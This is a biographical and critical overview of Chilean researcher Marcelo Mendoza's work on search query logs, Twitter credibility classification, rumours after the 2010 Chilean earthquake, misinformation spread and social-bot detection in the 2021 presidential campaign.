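# Marcelo Mendoza, Chilean researcher on web data, online credibility and language processing

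## Education, academic posts and early work on web search

Marcelo Mendoza is a Chilean computer scientist who builds software to analyse text and studies how information spreads online. He is an associate professor in the computer science department of the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (Universidad Católica) in Santiago. He is known largely for "Information Credibility on Twitter", a 2011 conference paper with Carlos Castillo and Barbara Poblete that tested whether a program could estimate how believable news on Twitter was. Before that, he worked mostly with the records that search engines keep of what people type and what they then click.

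### Career

Mendoza trained as an electronics engineer. His homepage from his postdoctoral years, *Marcelo Mendoza R*, lists a first degree in engineering science (1997), the professional title of electronics engineer (2000) and a master's in informatics (2001), all from the Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María (UTFSM). He received a doctorate in computer science from the Universidad de Chile in 2007. The same page lists sixteen papers, which show his change of field. Three deal with signal and image processing, such as aligning images by Fourier transform, and the other thirteen, which begin in 2004, are about searching and organising the web.

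Mendoza was working at the Universidad de Valparaíso in the year he finished his doctorate, according to the affiliation listed in *Improving search engines by query clustering* (Baeza-Yates, Hurtado and Mendoza, 2007). He then held a postdoctoral position with Yahoo Research in the Universidad de Chile's computer science department from 2009 to August 2010.

His next known post was back at UTFSM. By September 2019 he was supervising theses in its informatics department, including Pérez Castro's *Diseño e implementación de un motor de búsqueda sobre la red chilena* (2019), on a search engine for the Chilean web. He was still at UTFSM in April 2021, according to a press release from IW3C2, the committee behind the main annual conference on web research, *The International World Wide Web Conference Committee Selects "Information Credibility on Twitter"* (2021). By July 2023 he had moved to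 Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, whose *Claustro profesores, área Ciencia de la Computación* (2023) lists him among its doctoral faculty.

He is also an associate researcher at Chile's Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data (IMFD) and a principal investigator at the country's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), according to his staff profile at Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile. He is a founder and former president of the Chilean Association of Pattern Recognition, according to his profile at the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), where he is vice chair of a panel on AI auditing.

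The same profile lists more than 7,200 citations for him and an h-index of 20, which means that twenty of his papers have at least twenty citations each. His other papers have at most twenty each, so a small group of papers must account for most of the total. The 2011 Twitter paper alone had passed 1,900 citations by April 2021.

### Collaborators

As a doctoral student, Mendoza developed the query clustering method with Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Carlos Hurtado, both then at the Universidad de Chile's Center for Web Research. He later wrote with Baeza-Yates on the intentions behind web searches, and with Hurtado on using click records to keep web directories up to date. He also worked with Georges Dupret on how to recommend queries that would bring up more useful pages, while most recommenders offered related queries.

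Barbara Poblete worked with Mendoza in both periods. According to her record at ANID, Chile's national research agency, she was at Yahoo Labs in Santiago from 2008 to 2011, so her time there overlapped with his postdoc. They wrote together about how a search engine should distribute queries among its machines, and then about Twitter, including its credibility, how to measure sentiment, and how to estimate earthquake damage from what people post. Castillo was the third author of the credibility work and also worked with Mendoza on analysing the text of television news.

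Two more recent co-authors have been important to Mendoza's research on false content. Eliana Providel has worked with him on detecting rumours, particularly in Spanish, and on social bots, which are accounts run wholly or partly by software. Sebastián Valenzuela has worked with him on misinformation in Chile, including the gap between what journalists and their audiences expect when they encounter fake content.

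### How clicks become query suggestions

A query log is a search engine's record of its use. *Mining Query Logs* (Silvestri, 2010) reproduces an example in which each line holds a user number, the query, the time, the position of the result the user clicked and the site's address. Companies rarely publish such logs. In 2006 the internet company AOL released more than 20 million queries from over 650,000 customers, with numbers in place of names. Each number linked all of one person's searches, so a single revealing query could expose the rest. AOL dismissed two employees over the release.

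The Chilean group worked with logs from the search engine TodoCL. Baeza-Yates writes in *Web Usage Mining in Search Engines* that TodoCL covered only the Chilean web, meaning .cl addresses and sites hosted by Chilean providers. Its queries averaged 1.1 words, compared with 2.3 to 2.6 on the international engines AltaVista, Excite and Fast. One word is often ambiguous, and two people who want the same thing may well type different words.

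Baeza-Yates, Hurtado and Mendoza presented a query recommender based on query clustering at a workshop in 2004, in *Query Recommendation Using Query Logs in Search Engines*. Baeza-Yates and colleagues published the framework as a journal article in 2007. The fullest open account of how it works is *Applications of Web Query Mining*, a 2005 overview by the senior author, Baeza-Yates. Earlier methods treated two queries as similar if they shared words or led to clicks on the same pages. Because queries are short and clicks are few, both tests usually gave a similarity of zero. The new method is based on the text of the pages people clicked.

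For each query q, the method builds a list of weights, one for every term t_i in the vocabulary (leaving out very common words such as "the"):

q[i] = Σ_u Pop(u, q) × Tf(t_i, u) / max_t Tf(t, u)

Here u runs over the clicked pages. Pop(u, q) is the number of clicks on page u by people who typed q, and Tf(t_i, u) is the number of times the term occurs on that page. Dividing Tf(t_i, u) by the count of the page's most frequent term stops long pages from dominating. A term therefore gets a high weight if it is prominent on pages that many searchers clicked.

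Take two queries with no word in common, "dress bride" and "wedding cake", and suppose the log holds the following clicks (the numbers are invented):

| Query | Page | Clicks | Terms on the page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dress bride | A | 3 | dress 10, wedding 5 |
| dress bride | B | 1 | wedding 8, dress 4 |
| wedding cake | C | 2 | wedding 6, cake 6 |

For "dress bride", the weight of *dress* is 3 × 10/10 + 1 × 4/8 = 3.5, and the weight of *wedding* is 3 × 5/10 + 1 × 8/8 = 2.5. For "wedding cake", *wedding* and *cake* each get 2 × 6/6 = 2.

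The method then compares the two lists by their cosine, treating each list as a vector. It multiplies the weights term by term, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Only *wedding* appears in both lists, so the sum is 2.5 × 2 = 5. The lengths are about 4.30 and 2.83, so the similarity is 5 / (4.30 × 2.83), or roughly 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The queries share no word and no clicked page, so both older tests would have scored them at 0.

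The researchers then grouped the queries using k-means, a standard procedure that assigns each item to the nearest of k group centres, recalculates the centres and repeats. They chose k by running the program several times with different values. One of the resulting groups contained "car sales", "cars Iquique" (a city in northern Chile), "cars used", "new cars" and "diesel". Because "diesel" shares no word with the other queries, a method that compared only wording would have left it out.

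To make suggestions, the program finds the group C that contains the user's query q and scores every other query q_i in it:

Rank(q_i) = Σ_u Sim(q, u) × Pop(u, q_i)

The sum runs over the pages clicked for queries in the group, and Sim(q, u) is the cosine between the query's list and the page's terms. In the invented example, page C has a similarity of 0.41 to "dress bride" and got two clicks from people searching for "wedding cake", so "wedding cake" scores about 0.82 as a suggestion. With eight clicks, it would score about 3.3.

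The researchers had found popular queries in the log whose answers interested few people, so they did not simply suggest the most frequent query in the group. In the real TodoCL results for "dress bride", the top suggestion was "house of bride", with a popularity of 2, ahead of "dress wedding" with 7, and "wedding cake" came fourth.

A similar formula can reorder the search results. It multiplies each page's similarity to the query by the clicks the page received across the whole group, and the engine can combine the result with its normal ranking. A page may then rank higher for a query few people have typed because people who worded the same request differently clicked on it.

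### What the test measured

The evaluation in Baeza-Yates used fifteen days of TodoCL's log, with a little over 6,000 queries that had led to at least one click, and more than 22,000 clicks on 18,527 different pages. That is about 1.2 clicks per page, so counting shared pages would have found little. The researchers drew ten queries at random, weighted by how often people typed them, and several people judged whether each suggestion was relevant to the original query. On average, 70% of the first six suggestions were relevant. The scoring formula did much better than popularity alone, and the reordered search results were more precise than TodoCL's own over the top ten.

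This is decent evidence that the idea works, but weak evidence of how well. The test covered at most sixty suggestions, six for each of ten queries. Sampling by frequency also favours common queries, which have the most clicks to learn from, so the figure for rare queries is probably lower. A query that nobody has typed before has no clicks, so the method as tested cannot place it in a group. Baeza-Yates suggests getting round this by indexing the terms of past queries. The 70% figure is for the 2004–05 version. By the time of the overview, the group was already adding corrections for people's known tendency to click on results partly because they are near the top of the page.

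Baeza-Yates openly states the method's deeper assumption that a click counts as a recommendation, since people mostly do not click on bad pages. This is good enough for suggesting searches. But a click shows only that a page looked promising, and someone may click on a false story as readily as on a true one. The same problem arises, with more at stake, when reposts on Twitter are used to decide whether to believe a message.

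### The 2021 Seoul Test of Time Award

Mendoza began to move from search to social media because of the magnitude 8.8 earthquake that struck Chile in February 2010, when he was at Yahoo Research in Santiago. Twitter had become popular in Chile during the previous year's political campaign, and rumours of mass looting spread in the days after the earthquake. Some looting did happen, but much less than people expected. In a statement that IW3C2 published in 2021, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete recalled that they had wanted to know whether social media had fed the fear of looting. "In the end, we never addressed that question," they wrote. They turned instead to credibility on social media in general.

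The resulting paper won the 2021 Seoul Test of Time Award, which IW3C2 gives each year to a paper from one of its past conferences. According to IW3C2's *Seoul Test of Time Award*, the first award went to Sergey Brin and Larry Page for their description of Google. The 2022 award went to Takeshi Sakaki, Makoto Okazaki and Yutaka Matsuo for another study involving Twitter and earthquakes, on detecting events from tweets in real time.

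The committee chose the paper in 2021 mainly because it had identified misinformation on Twitter as an important problem early on and had applied machine learning to it. The committee also pointed to the paper's citations and the growing importance of the subject. Wendy Hall, who chaired the committee, called the paper "one of the first to undertake a serious study in this area". The committee was judging foresight and influence, and did not set out to assess how accurate the method was.

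### Terms

The press release uses "credibility" and "misinformation" interchangeably, but they are different things. *Credibility* is how believable readers judge a message or topic to be, whether or not it is true. A *rumour* is a claim that circulates before anyone has confirmed or refuted it, so some rumours turn out to be true. *Misinformation* is false content, however it spreads. *Disinformation* is false content that someone spreads to deceive, so the wording of a message may not be enough to identify it, because intent matters too.

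A *classifier* is a program that learns from labelled examples how to assign new items to categories, such as "credible" and "not credible". Researchers usually report its *precision*, the share of the items it flags that belong to the category, and its *recall*, the share of the category's items that it flags. If 100 of 1,000 messages are false rumours and a classifier flags 80 messages, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. A program that flagged all 1,000 would have 100% recall and 10% precision.

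## What he observed on Chilean social media: rumours and bots

Mendoza's first study of Twitter, *Twitter Under Crisis* (Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo, 2010), covered the four days from the earthquake of 27 February 2010. The three researchers wanted to know how far people could rely on Twitter in an emergency. In a part of the study they called preliminary, they compared how users reacted to true and false reports. They presented the results again in *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media* (Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete, 2013), where they also used the earthquake tweets to test a classifier.

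### The 2010 earthquake

Twitter provided no reliable location data for its users, so the researchers collected every tweet from Santiago's time zone, plus tweets with keywords such as #terremotochile or the names of affected towns. This gave them 4,727,524 tweets from 716,344 users. Because the filter was broad, many of these tweets must have had nothing to do with the earthquake.

On the first day, people mostly tweeted about the earthquake and tsunami warnings, according to journalist Jennifer Valentino-DeVries's account of the study. The next topics were missing people and requests for help, followed by news that the quake might have shifted the Earth's axis. Castillo and colleagues saw two patterns in reposts made within half an hour of the earthquake. Some formed a propagation tree, a branching record of who reposted a message from whom. Others contained loops because people were also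 commenting and replying to each other.

For the comparison, the researchers picked seven confirmed truths and seven false rumours by hand, partly from their own knowledge of the crisis. Each case needed roughly 1,000 tweets or more and a reliable outside source confirming whether it was true. After discarding identical reposts, they had between 42 and 700 tweets per case, and they labelled each one as affirming, denying or questioning the claim. The percentages here exclude unrelated or unclear tweets.

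| Claim | Affirm | Deny | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Seven confirmed truths** | 1,123 (97.1%) | 4 (0.3%) | 30 (2.6%) |
| **Seven false rumours** | 502 (32.3%) | 836 (53.8%) | 216 (13.9%) |
| Tsunami warning in Valparaíso | 45 | 605 | 27 |
| Looting in some districts of Santiago | 218 | 2 | 20 |
| Villarrica volcano has become active | 55 | 79 | 76 |
| The vessel Huáscar is missing | 54 | 66 | 63 |
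| Water tower broken in Rancagua | 62 | 38 | 20 |
| Footballer Gary Medel's cousin is a victim | 44 | 34 | 2 |
| Death of the singer Ricardo Arjona | 24 | 12 | 8 |

The researchers concluded in 2010 that "the Twitter community works like a collaborative filter of information", a passage the crisis-mapping blog iRevolutions quoted that year. They suggested that Twitter could warn readers when many other users were questioning a message.

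The totals depend heavily on the Valparaíso tsunami warning, though, which supplied 605 of the 836 denials. Castillo and colleagues do not recalculate the figures without it, but their table includes the counts needed to do so. For the other six rumours, about twice as many tweets affirmed them (457 of 877, or about 52%) as denied them (231, or about 26%).

Users still questioned and denied false rumours more often than true reports. Excluding the Valparaíso rumour, questions made up about 22% of the tweets about false rumours, compared with 2.6% for true reports. Denials made up at least 27% of the tweets for six of the seven rumours, but no more than 3% for any true report. Doubt on Twitter was therefore a useful sign that a report was false, even though users often failed to reject the rumour.

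The false rumour of looting in Santiago is the exception, with 218 tweets affirming it and 2 denying it. A true report that people had looted a supermarket in Concepción drew 149 affirmations and no denials, so counting denials would not have distinguished the two. Questions were a weak clue, making up about 8% of tweets about the false report and 1% of those about the true one. Perhaps few people denied the Santiago rumour because looting was happening elsewhere, which made it plausible, and few could check a claim about "some districts".

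The table is not enough to determine whether social media fed the fear of looting. In their IW3C2 statement, the researchers recalled that they had started with this question but never addressed it. The table counts distinct messages, so a denial that thousands of people reposted unchanged counts once, and it does not record how many people read a message or were frightened by it.

Official statements would not have been a safe test of truth during the crisis. Twitter users quickly reported that a tsunami had hit the coastal towns of Iloca and Duao, but the authorities at first ignored it. The tsunami turned out to be one of the most destructive parts of the disaster.

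A reader of the iRevolutions post raised a different objection, commenting that a rumour "bad actors" spread on purpose would be more dangerous and that the Chilean data did not cover that case. This is right, and Castillo and colleagues say themselves that they do not focus on wilful deception. Their labels record what people wrote about a claim, but not who started it or why. Someone who plans a false rumour can also plan for the doubters, for instance by having many accounts affirm it at once.

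### True, false and imprecise claims, 2019–2021

Fourteen hand-picked cases from one disaster are not much to generalise from. A decade later, for *A Study on Information Disorders on Social Networks* (2023), Mendoza, Valenzuela and colleagues collected a much larger set of 1,000 claims that professional fact-checkers at three Chilean outlets had checked between October 2019 and October 2021. The period begins with the "social outbreak", when protests over transport fares grew into an uprising against inequality. It also includes the pandemic, the start of work on a new constitution and the 2021 election campaign. Providel, Mendoza and colleagues had already released CLNews in 2022, which they presented as the first dataset on the social outbreak for analysing disinformation.

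The outlet Fast Check CL, where a co-author worked, supplied 656 of the 1,000 claims. Each outlet had its own rating system, so the researchers merged the ratings into three groups: 375 true claims, 373 false and 249 imprecise. "Imprecise" covers half-truths and old content presented as current. The researchers dropped three claims that nobody could verify. These counts don't measure how much of Chilean social media was false, because fact-checkers choose which claims to check.

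The researchers traced 341 of the claims to Twitter, and 307 were still accessible when they collected the data in early 2022. Those 307 claims had produced 302,784 reposts and 94,469 replies. The researchers built a tree for each claim from the replies alone, and measured its size, depth and breadth. If Ana posts a claim, Bruno and Carla reply to her, and Diego replies to Bruno, the tree has a size of 4 (the total number of messages), a depth of 2 (the longest chain of replies) and a breadth of 2 (the most messages at any one level).

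| Average per claim | True | False | Imprecise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | 6.92 | 9.13 | 9.92 |
| Size | 485 | 457 | 679 |
| Breadth | 332 | 299 | 380 |

True claims had the shallowest trees. The difference in depth was clear between true and imprecise claims (p about 0.01, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the groups did not differ), but less clear between true and false claims (p about 0.08).

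The results on size are harder to interpret. Mendoza and colleagues write that false content reached more people than the rest, but on average its trees were the smallest of the three groups. This is partly due to a few very large threads about true claims, which the researchers link to the first COVID-19 health alert. The largest true tree had 14,237 messages and the largest false one 3,570. Without the largest tree in each group, the average falls to about 378 messages for true claims and 429 for false ones. A typical false claim may well have drawn more replies than a typical true one, but medians would show this better than averages, and the article does not give them.

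The article also reports that false content took two hours to engage 3,000 users, while true content took six. Trees of imprecise content reached a depth of 20 in two hours, while those of true content took fifteen hours. But false trees ended with 457 messages on average, so the typical false claim never came near 3,000 users. Unless the researchers counted users in some other way, the growth figures can only describe the few largest threads.

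A more basic problem with using these trees to measure spread is that they leave out reposts, which made up 76% of the tweets. A deep reply tree is a long conversation, and people also have long conversations when they disagree. After the 2010 earthquake, false rumours drew far more denials and questions than true reports did. Some of the extra depth of false and imprecise threads may likewise come from users telling each other that the claim is wrong.

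The researchers also found that threads about true claims used more proper nouns and place names and fewer verbs than threads about false claims. They were also slightly harder to read, scoring 64 against 68 on a Spanish readability scale where higher means easier. These scores reflect the wording of both the claims and the replies. The researchers state in the abstract that users with weaker reading comprehension were more likely to share false information, but they measured only how readable the texts were and did not test the users.

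For Facebook and Instagram the researchers had only total reactions, from CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Meta that covered public pages, groups and verified profiles. The two platforms gave opposite results:

| Average reactions per claim | True | False | Imprecise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook (38 claims) | 5,401 | 19,347 | 843 |
| Instagram (75 claims) | 93,015 | 47,184 | 56,254 |

The Facebook averages are based on only 12 true, 20 false and 6 imprecise claims, so one or two very popular posts could have produced the gap. The Instagram figures include video views, which take much less effort than comments. Still, the disagreement is a good reason not to say that false claims do better on social media in general.

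Even a solid difference in spread would not show that falsehood caused it. False claims may have come from accounts with more followers, or dealt with subjects that people were already angry about. Separating these causes would require changing one thing at a time, as in an experiment or in the simulated conversations that Mendoza worked on later. The fact-checkers also rated only whether a claim was accurate, so the study measures misinformation but does not show how much of it was disinformation, posted by people who knew it was false.

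### Finding bots by the company they keep

Mendoza has worked on two methods for finding bots, which are one way to spread a message on purpose. One method, described in *Bots in social and interaction networks* (Mendoza, Tesconi and Cresci, 2020), starts from an account's relationships and requires only a small sample of known bots.

1. The program records two kinds of tie between accounts: social connections (who follows whom) and interactions (such as who reposts whom).
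2. It turns each account's ties into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that accounts with similar ties get similar numbers.
3. It links accounts whose embeddings are close, which produces a new network based on similarity.
4. It marks the known bots in this network and lets the label spread to nearby accounts, with more weight on closer ones.

In the standard version of the last step, an account's score is the average of its neighbours' scores, weighted by closeness. In an invented example, an account has a closeness of 0.9 to a known bot, which scores 1, and 0.3 to an account that so far scores 0. Its score is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. The program repeats this across the network, so the label can reach accounts with no direct link to a known bot.

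The method reached an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the best competing technique. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. Because the method ignores wording, it can work in any language. Its weakness is probably its reliance on ties between accounts, which may lead it to mistake a person with many ties to bots for a bot, or to miss a new kind of bot with different ties.

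Mendoza, Tesconi and Cresci also applied the method to a large set of retweets. They found several clusters of bots, some much better integrated with ordinary users than others, and a significant group of users who regularly encountered bots and their content. These findings are evidence of exposure, but they are not specific to Chile and do not show whether the bots changed anyone's mind.

### Bots in the 2021 presidential campaign

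The second method, Botcheck, classifies each account separately. Mendoza, Providel and colleagues describe it in *Detection and impact estimation of social bots in the Chilean Twitter network* (2024). They built it because many studies of Spanish-language bots relied on tools trained on English. They used 6,511 mainly Spanish-language accounts from Twibot-20, a public research dataset. People had labelled 2,929 of these accounts as bots and 3,582 as human. Botcheck calculates 265 features from an account's profile, activity pattern and 100 most recent tweets, then classifies the account with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote.

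In tests on accounts held back from training, Botcheck classified 91% correctly. The better of two versions of Botometer, a widely used detector, classified 73% correctly and found only about half of the bots. Botcheck was trained on accounts from the same dataset, so this comparison probably overstates its advantage. The text of the tweets mattered most. A version that used only profiles was right 54% of the time, slightly worse than calling every account human.

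The researchers then studied the 2021 presidential election, in which the left-wing Gabriel Boric faced the right-wing José Antonio Kast in the second round. In November and December they collected the two candidates' follower lists, about 1.06 million entries, and sampled 10% of them. Botcheck flagged 5,038 of the 106,050 sampled accounts as bots, or just under 5%. The rate was almost the same for accounts that followed only Boric (4.8%) and those that followed only Kast (5.0%).

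To check these results, five annotators judged each of 1,060 randomly sampled accounts. At least four agreed on 875 accounts, labelling 71 as bots and 804 as human. Botcheck found 67 of the 71 bots and wrongly flagged 20 of the human accounts, for a recall of 94% and a precision of 77%.

Precision on the training dataset had been 95%, and Mendoza and colleagues take the drop as a sign that Botcheck gets worse as its training data age. But by their own figures, bots made up 45% of the training dataset and only 8% of the accounts in the check, which suggests a simpler explanation. When bots are rare, even a few mistakes about humans make up a large share of the accounts flagged. In a group of 1,000 accounts with 80 bots, Botcheck would catch about 69 of the bots and wrongly flag about 37 of the 920 humans at the rates from the first test, for a precision of 65%. Its precision in the check was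 higher than that, and it recognised humans slightly more often than before (98%, up from 96%). New types of bot may well defeat it eventually, but this check does not show it getting worse.

The 5% figure for bots is uncertain. It is a share of all sampled followers, including a very large number whose accounts the researchers could not reach. Among the accounts on which the annotators agreed, 8% were bots. The annotators did not agree on another 133 accounts that they could open, nearly twice the number they agreed were bots. These hard cases were left out of the check, so Botcheck's accuracy on them is unknown.

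The researchers used a program that places accounts on a left–right scale according to the words in their posts, and it placed 62% of the bots on the right. About 30% of the bots following Boric were ideologically opposed to him, while 4% of those following Kast were opposed to Kast. The bots following Kast were further to the right than his human followers, while Boric's bot and human followers had almost the same average position. Right-leaning bots also used more negative words than left-leaning ones, whichever candidate they followed.

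This fits a campaign in which some bots promoted Kast and others attacked Boric, and the researchers saw both supporting and attacking accounts when they read some of the timelines. But the word scores are averages over everything a bot had recently posted, so a negative score need not mean hostility to the candidate it followed. Candidates also do not choose their followers. Kast's campaign, independent supporters or somebody else could have run these accounts, and the researchers say they do not know who did. Not every bot is deceptive, either. The researchers' example of a Botcheck report is for the automated weather account of Chile's meteorological agency.

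The study did not measure any effect on voters, despite the words "impact estimation" in its title. To do that, the researchers would have needed to know at least who saw the bots' messages and what those people would have thought or done without them.

### Repeating the studies

Other researchers can check some of this work. Mendoza keeps the code for the 2020 detector in a public repository on his GitHub account, marcelomendoza. He and his co-authors also released the reply trees from the 2023 study. Researchers can request Botcheck's training data from the creators of Twibot-20.

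Collecting this kind of data is now much harder. For the election study, the researchers used Twitter's academic access to gather about 28,000 accounts a day. Twitter, now X, has since changed its rules, and Botcheck has to use a developer service that severely limits requests. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, so nobody can repeat the Facebook and Instagram counts in the same way.

Even when access was good, the researchers could not retrieve everything. By early 2022 they could no longer retrieve 34 of the 341 claims they had traced to Twitter, and CrowdTangle gave them only 38 of 73 from Facebook and 75 of 131 from Instagram. If the platforms had removed some of the missing posts for being false, the false claims that remained were the ones moderators had missed or tolerated. Mendoza and colleagues suggest that Twitter may have acted against some of the unreachable accounts for inauthentic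 activity, in which case the most obvious bots were gone before Botcheck could examine them.

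## Testing whether software can judge credibility

In the earthquake study, false rumours drew far more doubt than true reports. Mendoza and his co-authors then asked whether a program could learn to recognise such signs. In *Information Credibility on Twitter* (2011), Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete trained a classifier to predict which news topics people would believe, and reported 86% accuracy. When they redesigned the test two years later, their best accuracy was about 62%.

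### How the 2011 classifier worked

1. The researchers used Twitter Monitor, a system that detects bursts, or sudden jumps in how often certain keywords appear together. For each burst they collected the matching tweets from the two days around its peak. One topic, for example, consisted of tweets containing "cinco", "mayo" and at least one of "mexican", "party" and "celebrate". This gave them about 2,500 topics.
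2. They separated news from chat. For 383 randomly chosen topics, seven paid raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each read ten sample tweets. A label needed five of the seven votes, which left 113 topics as news, 134 as chat and 136 as unsure. A first classifier learned from these labels and then picked out 747 news topics from the whole collection.
3. Seven raters judged how credible each of the 747 topics was, again from ten tweets and a short description.
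4. A program turned each topic into a list of features. Some came from the messages (length, question marks, links, positive and negative words) and some from the users (age of the account, number of followers, number of past tweets). Others described the topic as a whole, such as the share of tweets with a link, or its propagation trees, such as their depth.
5. The researchers trained a decision tree, which sorts topics through a series of questions about their features. They used three-fold cross-validation: they divided the data into three parts, trained on two, tested on the third, and rotated until each part had served as the test.

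The raters judged 306 topics "almost certainly true", 237 "likely to be false" and 65 "almost certainly false". The researchers left out the other 139, which were ambiguous. The classifier therefore had to separate 306 credible topics from 302 less credible ones. In real use it would also have to classify the ambiguous topics, nearly a fifth of the total, so even if the 86% figure is sound, it would overstate how well the classifier would do.

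These labels record only how credible the stories seemed, because nobody checked whether they were true. The answers on offer also affected the labels. In a trial round the raters had called almost everything "likely to be true", so the researchers removed that option. A rater who thought a story was probably true then had to call it almost certainly true, call it likely to be false, or say they couldn't decide. Most topics in the "not credible" class (237 of 302) were rated only "likely to be false", and raters may have just mildly doubted some of them.

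### The most useful features

The decision tree first split topics by the share of their tweets that contained a link. Topics with few links tended to be less credible. Negative words were associated with credible news, while question marks and smiling emoticons were associated with less credible news. People were also more likely to believe topics whose authors had already written many tweets, and topics with many reposts at one level of the propagation tree.

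The raters could see links and question marks in the ten tweets, so the classifier may have learned which cues they relied on. It would then predict belief successfully, but someone could add a link to help a hoax pass. The propagation features are harder to explain this way, because the raters read a sample of tweets and did not see the propagation tree.

Castillo and colleagues also trained separate trees on four smaller groups of features:

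| Features used | Accuracy | Credible topics found | Less credible topics found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text (20 features) | 74% | 64% | 85% |
| Authors and their connections (7) | 73% | 67% | 79% |
| Propagation (6) | 76% | 61% | 91% |
| Share of tweets with the most common link, hashtag, mention or author (4) | 79% | 73% | 85% |
| Full classifier | 86% | 83% | 89% |

The researchers concluded that text and author features alone are not enough, and that propagation is very relevant for finding less credible news. But the differences are small. The percentages for the four groups are all consistent with a test on just 66 topics, 33 of each kind. If the test was that size, the best group got four more topics right than the worst (52 against 48).

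### The 2013 redesign

In their 2013 article, Castillo and colleagues reported the same ratings as before but tested the credibility classifier on 152 credible and 136 not-credible topics. They did not explain why there were now 288 topics instead of 608. They used leave-one-out validation, which means training on all the topics except one, testing on that one, and repeating this for every topic.

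A random forest performed best on the full set of features, classifying 178 topics correctly (61.8%). Always guessing "credible" would have got 152 right (52.8%). A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to give a score, reached 62.4% accuracy with 16 selected features.

Two other measures help to put these figures in context. *Kappa* compares a classifier's accuracy with the accuracy it would get by chance:

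κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the actual accuracy and p_e is the accuracy expected if the classifier had assigned the same labels at random. Kappa is 0 for chance performance and 1 for perfect performance. For the random forest, p_o was 0.618 and p_e about 0.507, giving a kappa of about 0.23. In 2011 the researchers had reported a kappa of 0.72.

*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen credible topic higher than a randomly chosen not-credible one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The credibility classifier's AUC was 0.64, so it would put about one pair in three in the wrong order.

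The classifier did better when the researchers kept only predictions above a score threshold, reaching 70% precision on 40% of the predictions. That precision could help to choose which topics a person should check first, but it is far too low for labelling news automatically.

The researchers then tried early prediction, using only the tweets posted before the first burst. Accuracy on credibility rose to about 75% and AUC to 0.86. This is surprising because the classifier had less data, and the researchers do not explain it. They reused the topics from the earlier experiments and do not describe setting any aside for testing. If the model had already been trained on later tweets about the same topics, the test was too easy, particularly because most features had similar values before and after the burst. The test also covered only topics that the first classifier had labelled as news, which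 may have been clearer cases. The method would need to be tested on new topics before anyone could rely on the 75% figure.

### Why the results fell

The 2011 test of the news-or-chat classifier has a problem that may also have affected the credibility test. Before testing the news-or-chat classifier, the researchers tripled their data by sampling with replacement. They drew topics at random and put each one back before drawing again, so many topics appear several times. If one copy of a topic is in the training set and another is in the test set, the classifier is tested on a topic whose correct label was in its training data.

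This very probably happened in the news-or-chat test. The reported accuracy of 89.121% equals 1,024 correct answers out of 1,149, and 1,149 is three times 383. With three-fold cross-validation on such a set, about six in seven test items would have an identical copy in the training data. In 2013, accuracy on this task fell to 80%, even though the researchers had made it easier by dropping the unsure topics.

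The researchers do not say whether they also resampled the data for the credibility test. If they did, duplicates could explain much of the fall from 86% to 62%. The published figures are not enough to tell. An accuracy of 86.0119% is impossible with 608 topics or with three times 608. It fits 289 correct out of 336, and the other figures fit 160 credible and 176 less credible topics. 300% resampling would produce a multiple of three, which 336 is, but this is weak evidence because a third of all whole numbers are multiples of three.

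Other explanations for the lower score look weaker. A change of method is not the reason, because the researchers tried the decision-tree method behind the 86% again in 2013 and it did not make the top three. They suggest that dividing topics into credible and not credible is unrealistic. That may well be why 62% was the limit, but they had used the same division in 2011. Having fewer topics could have lowered the score somewhat, though probably not by 24 points.

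Later work on rumour detection shows how much even near-duplicates can matter. *It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) compared splitting four public datasets at random with splitting them by date, keeping the newest posts for testing. On one dataset, Twitter16, the language model BERT had an F1 of 91.5 with the random split and 47.2 with the split by date, which is no better than guessing between two equally common classes. In the random test set, 26 of 83 posts were nearly identical to a training post, and BERT classified 25 of those 26 correctly. The drop was much smaller on the two larger datasets. The split by date is the fairer test because a classifier in use has to judge rumours it has not seen before.

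### Back to the earthquake

In 2013 the researchers also tested their classifiers, which they had trained on English topics, on Spanish tweets about the 2010 earthquake. They used only features that do not depend on language. A clustering program grouped the tweets, and six people (graduate students and the researchers) labelled a sample of the groups. Unlike the Mechanical Turk raters, these six separated confirmed truths from false rumours, so the researchers could check the classifiers against what was actually true.

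The test was very small, with 27 true clusters and 3 false ones. The model correctly classified 26 of the true clusters and one of the false ones. Its accuracy was 90%, the same as if it had labelled every cluster credible.

The AUC was 0.82, which the researchers considered good. But there were only three false clusters, so if the model had ranked one of them at the bottom instead of the top, the AUC would have changed by 0.33. The test shows that the program could run on Spanish tweets, but it was much too small to show that the program could find false rumours in them.

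| Credibility test | Accuracy | Accuracy from always guessing the larger class | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011, English topics | 86% | about 50% | not given |
| 2013, English topics | 62% | 53% | 0.64 |
| 2013, tweets before the burst | 75% | not given | 0.86 |
| 2013, Chilean earthquake | 90% | 90% | 0.82 |

### Groundwork for Spanish

The 2013 classifiers avoided the language problem by ignoring most of the wording. Newer language models can represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, but researchers need to know how well they do this in Spanish. *Evaluation Benchmarks for Spanish Sentence Representations* (Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues, 2022), which Mendoza co-wrote, introduces two sets of tests to measure this. One covers single sentences and sentence pairs, with tasks such as recognising the sentiment of a film review. The other covers discourse, or how sentences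 fit together. In one of its tasks, a program has to detect whether a sentence in a six-sentence passage has been replaced with one from elsewhere.

The researchers compared seven models. BETO, a version of BERT trained on Spanish, was best at classifying single sentences, with 76% accuracy against 70% for mBERT, which was trained on many languages. mBERT was best in four of the five groups of discourse tasks, but it identified the passages with a replaced sentence only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These results make mBERT a reasonable choice for following a conversation across several messages, and Mendoza's group used it that way in their next work on rumours.

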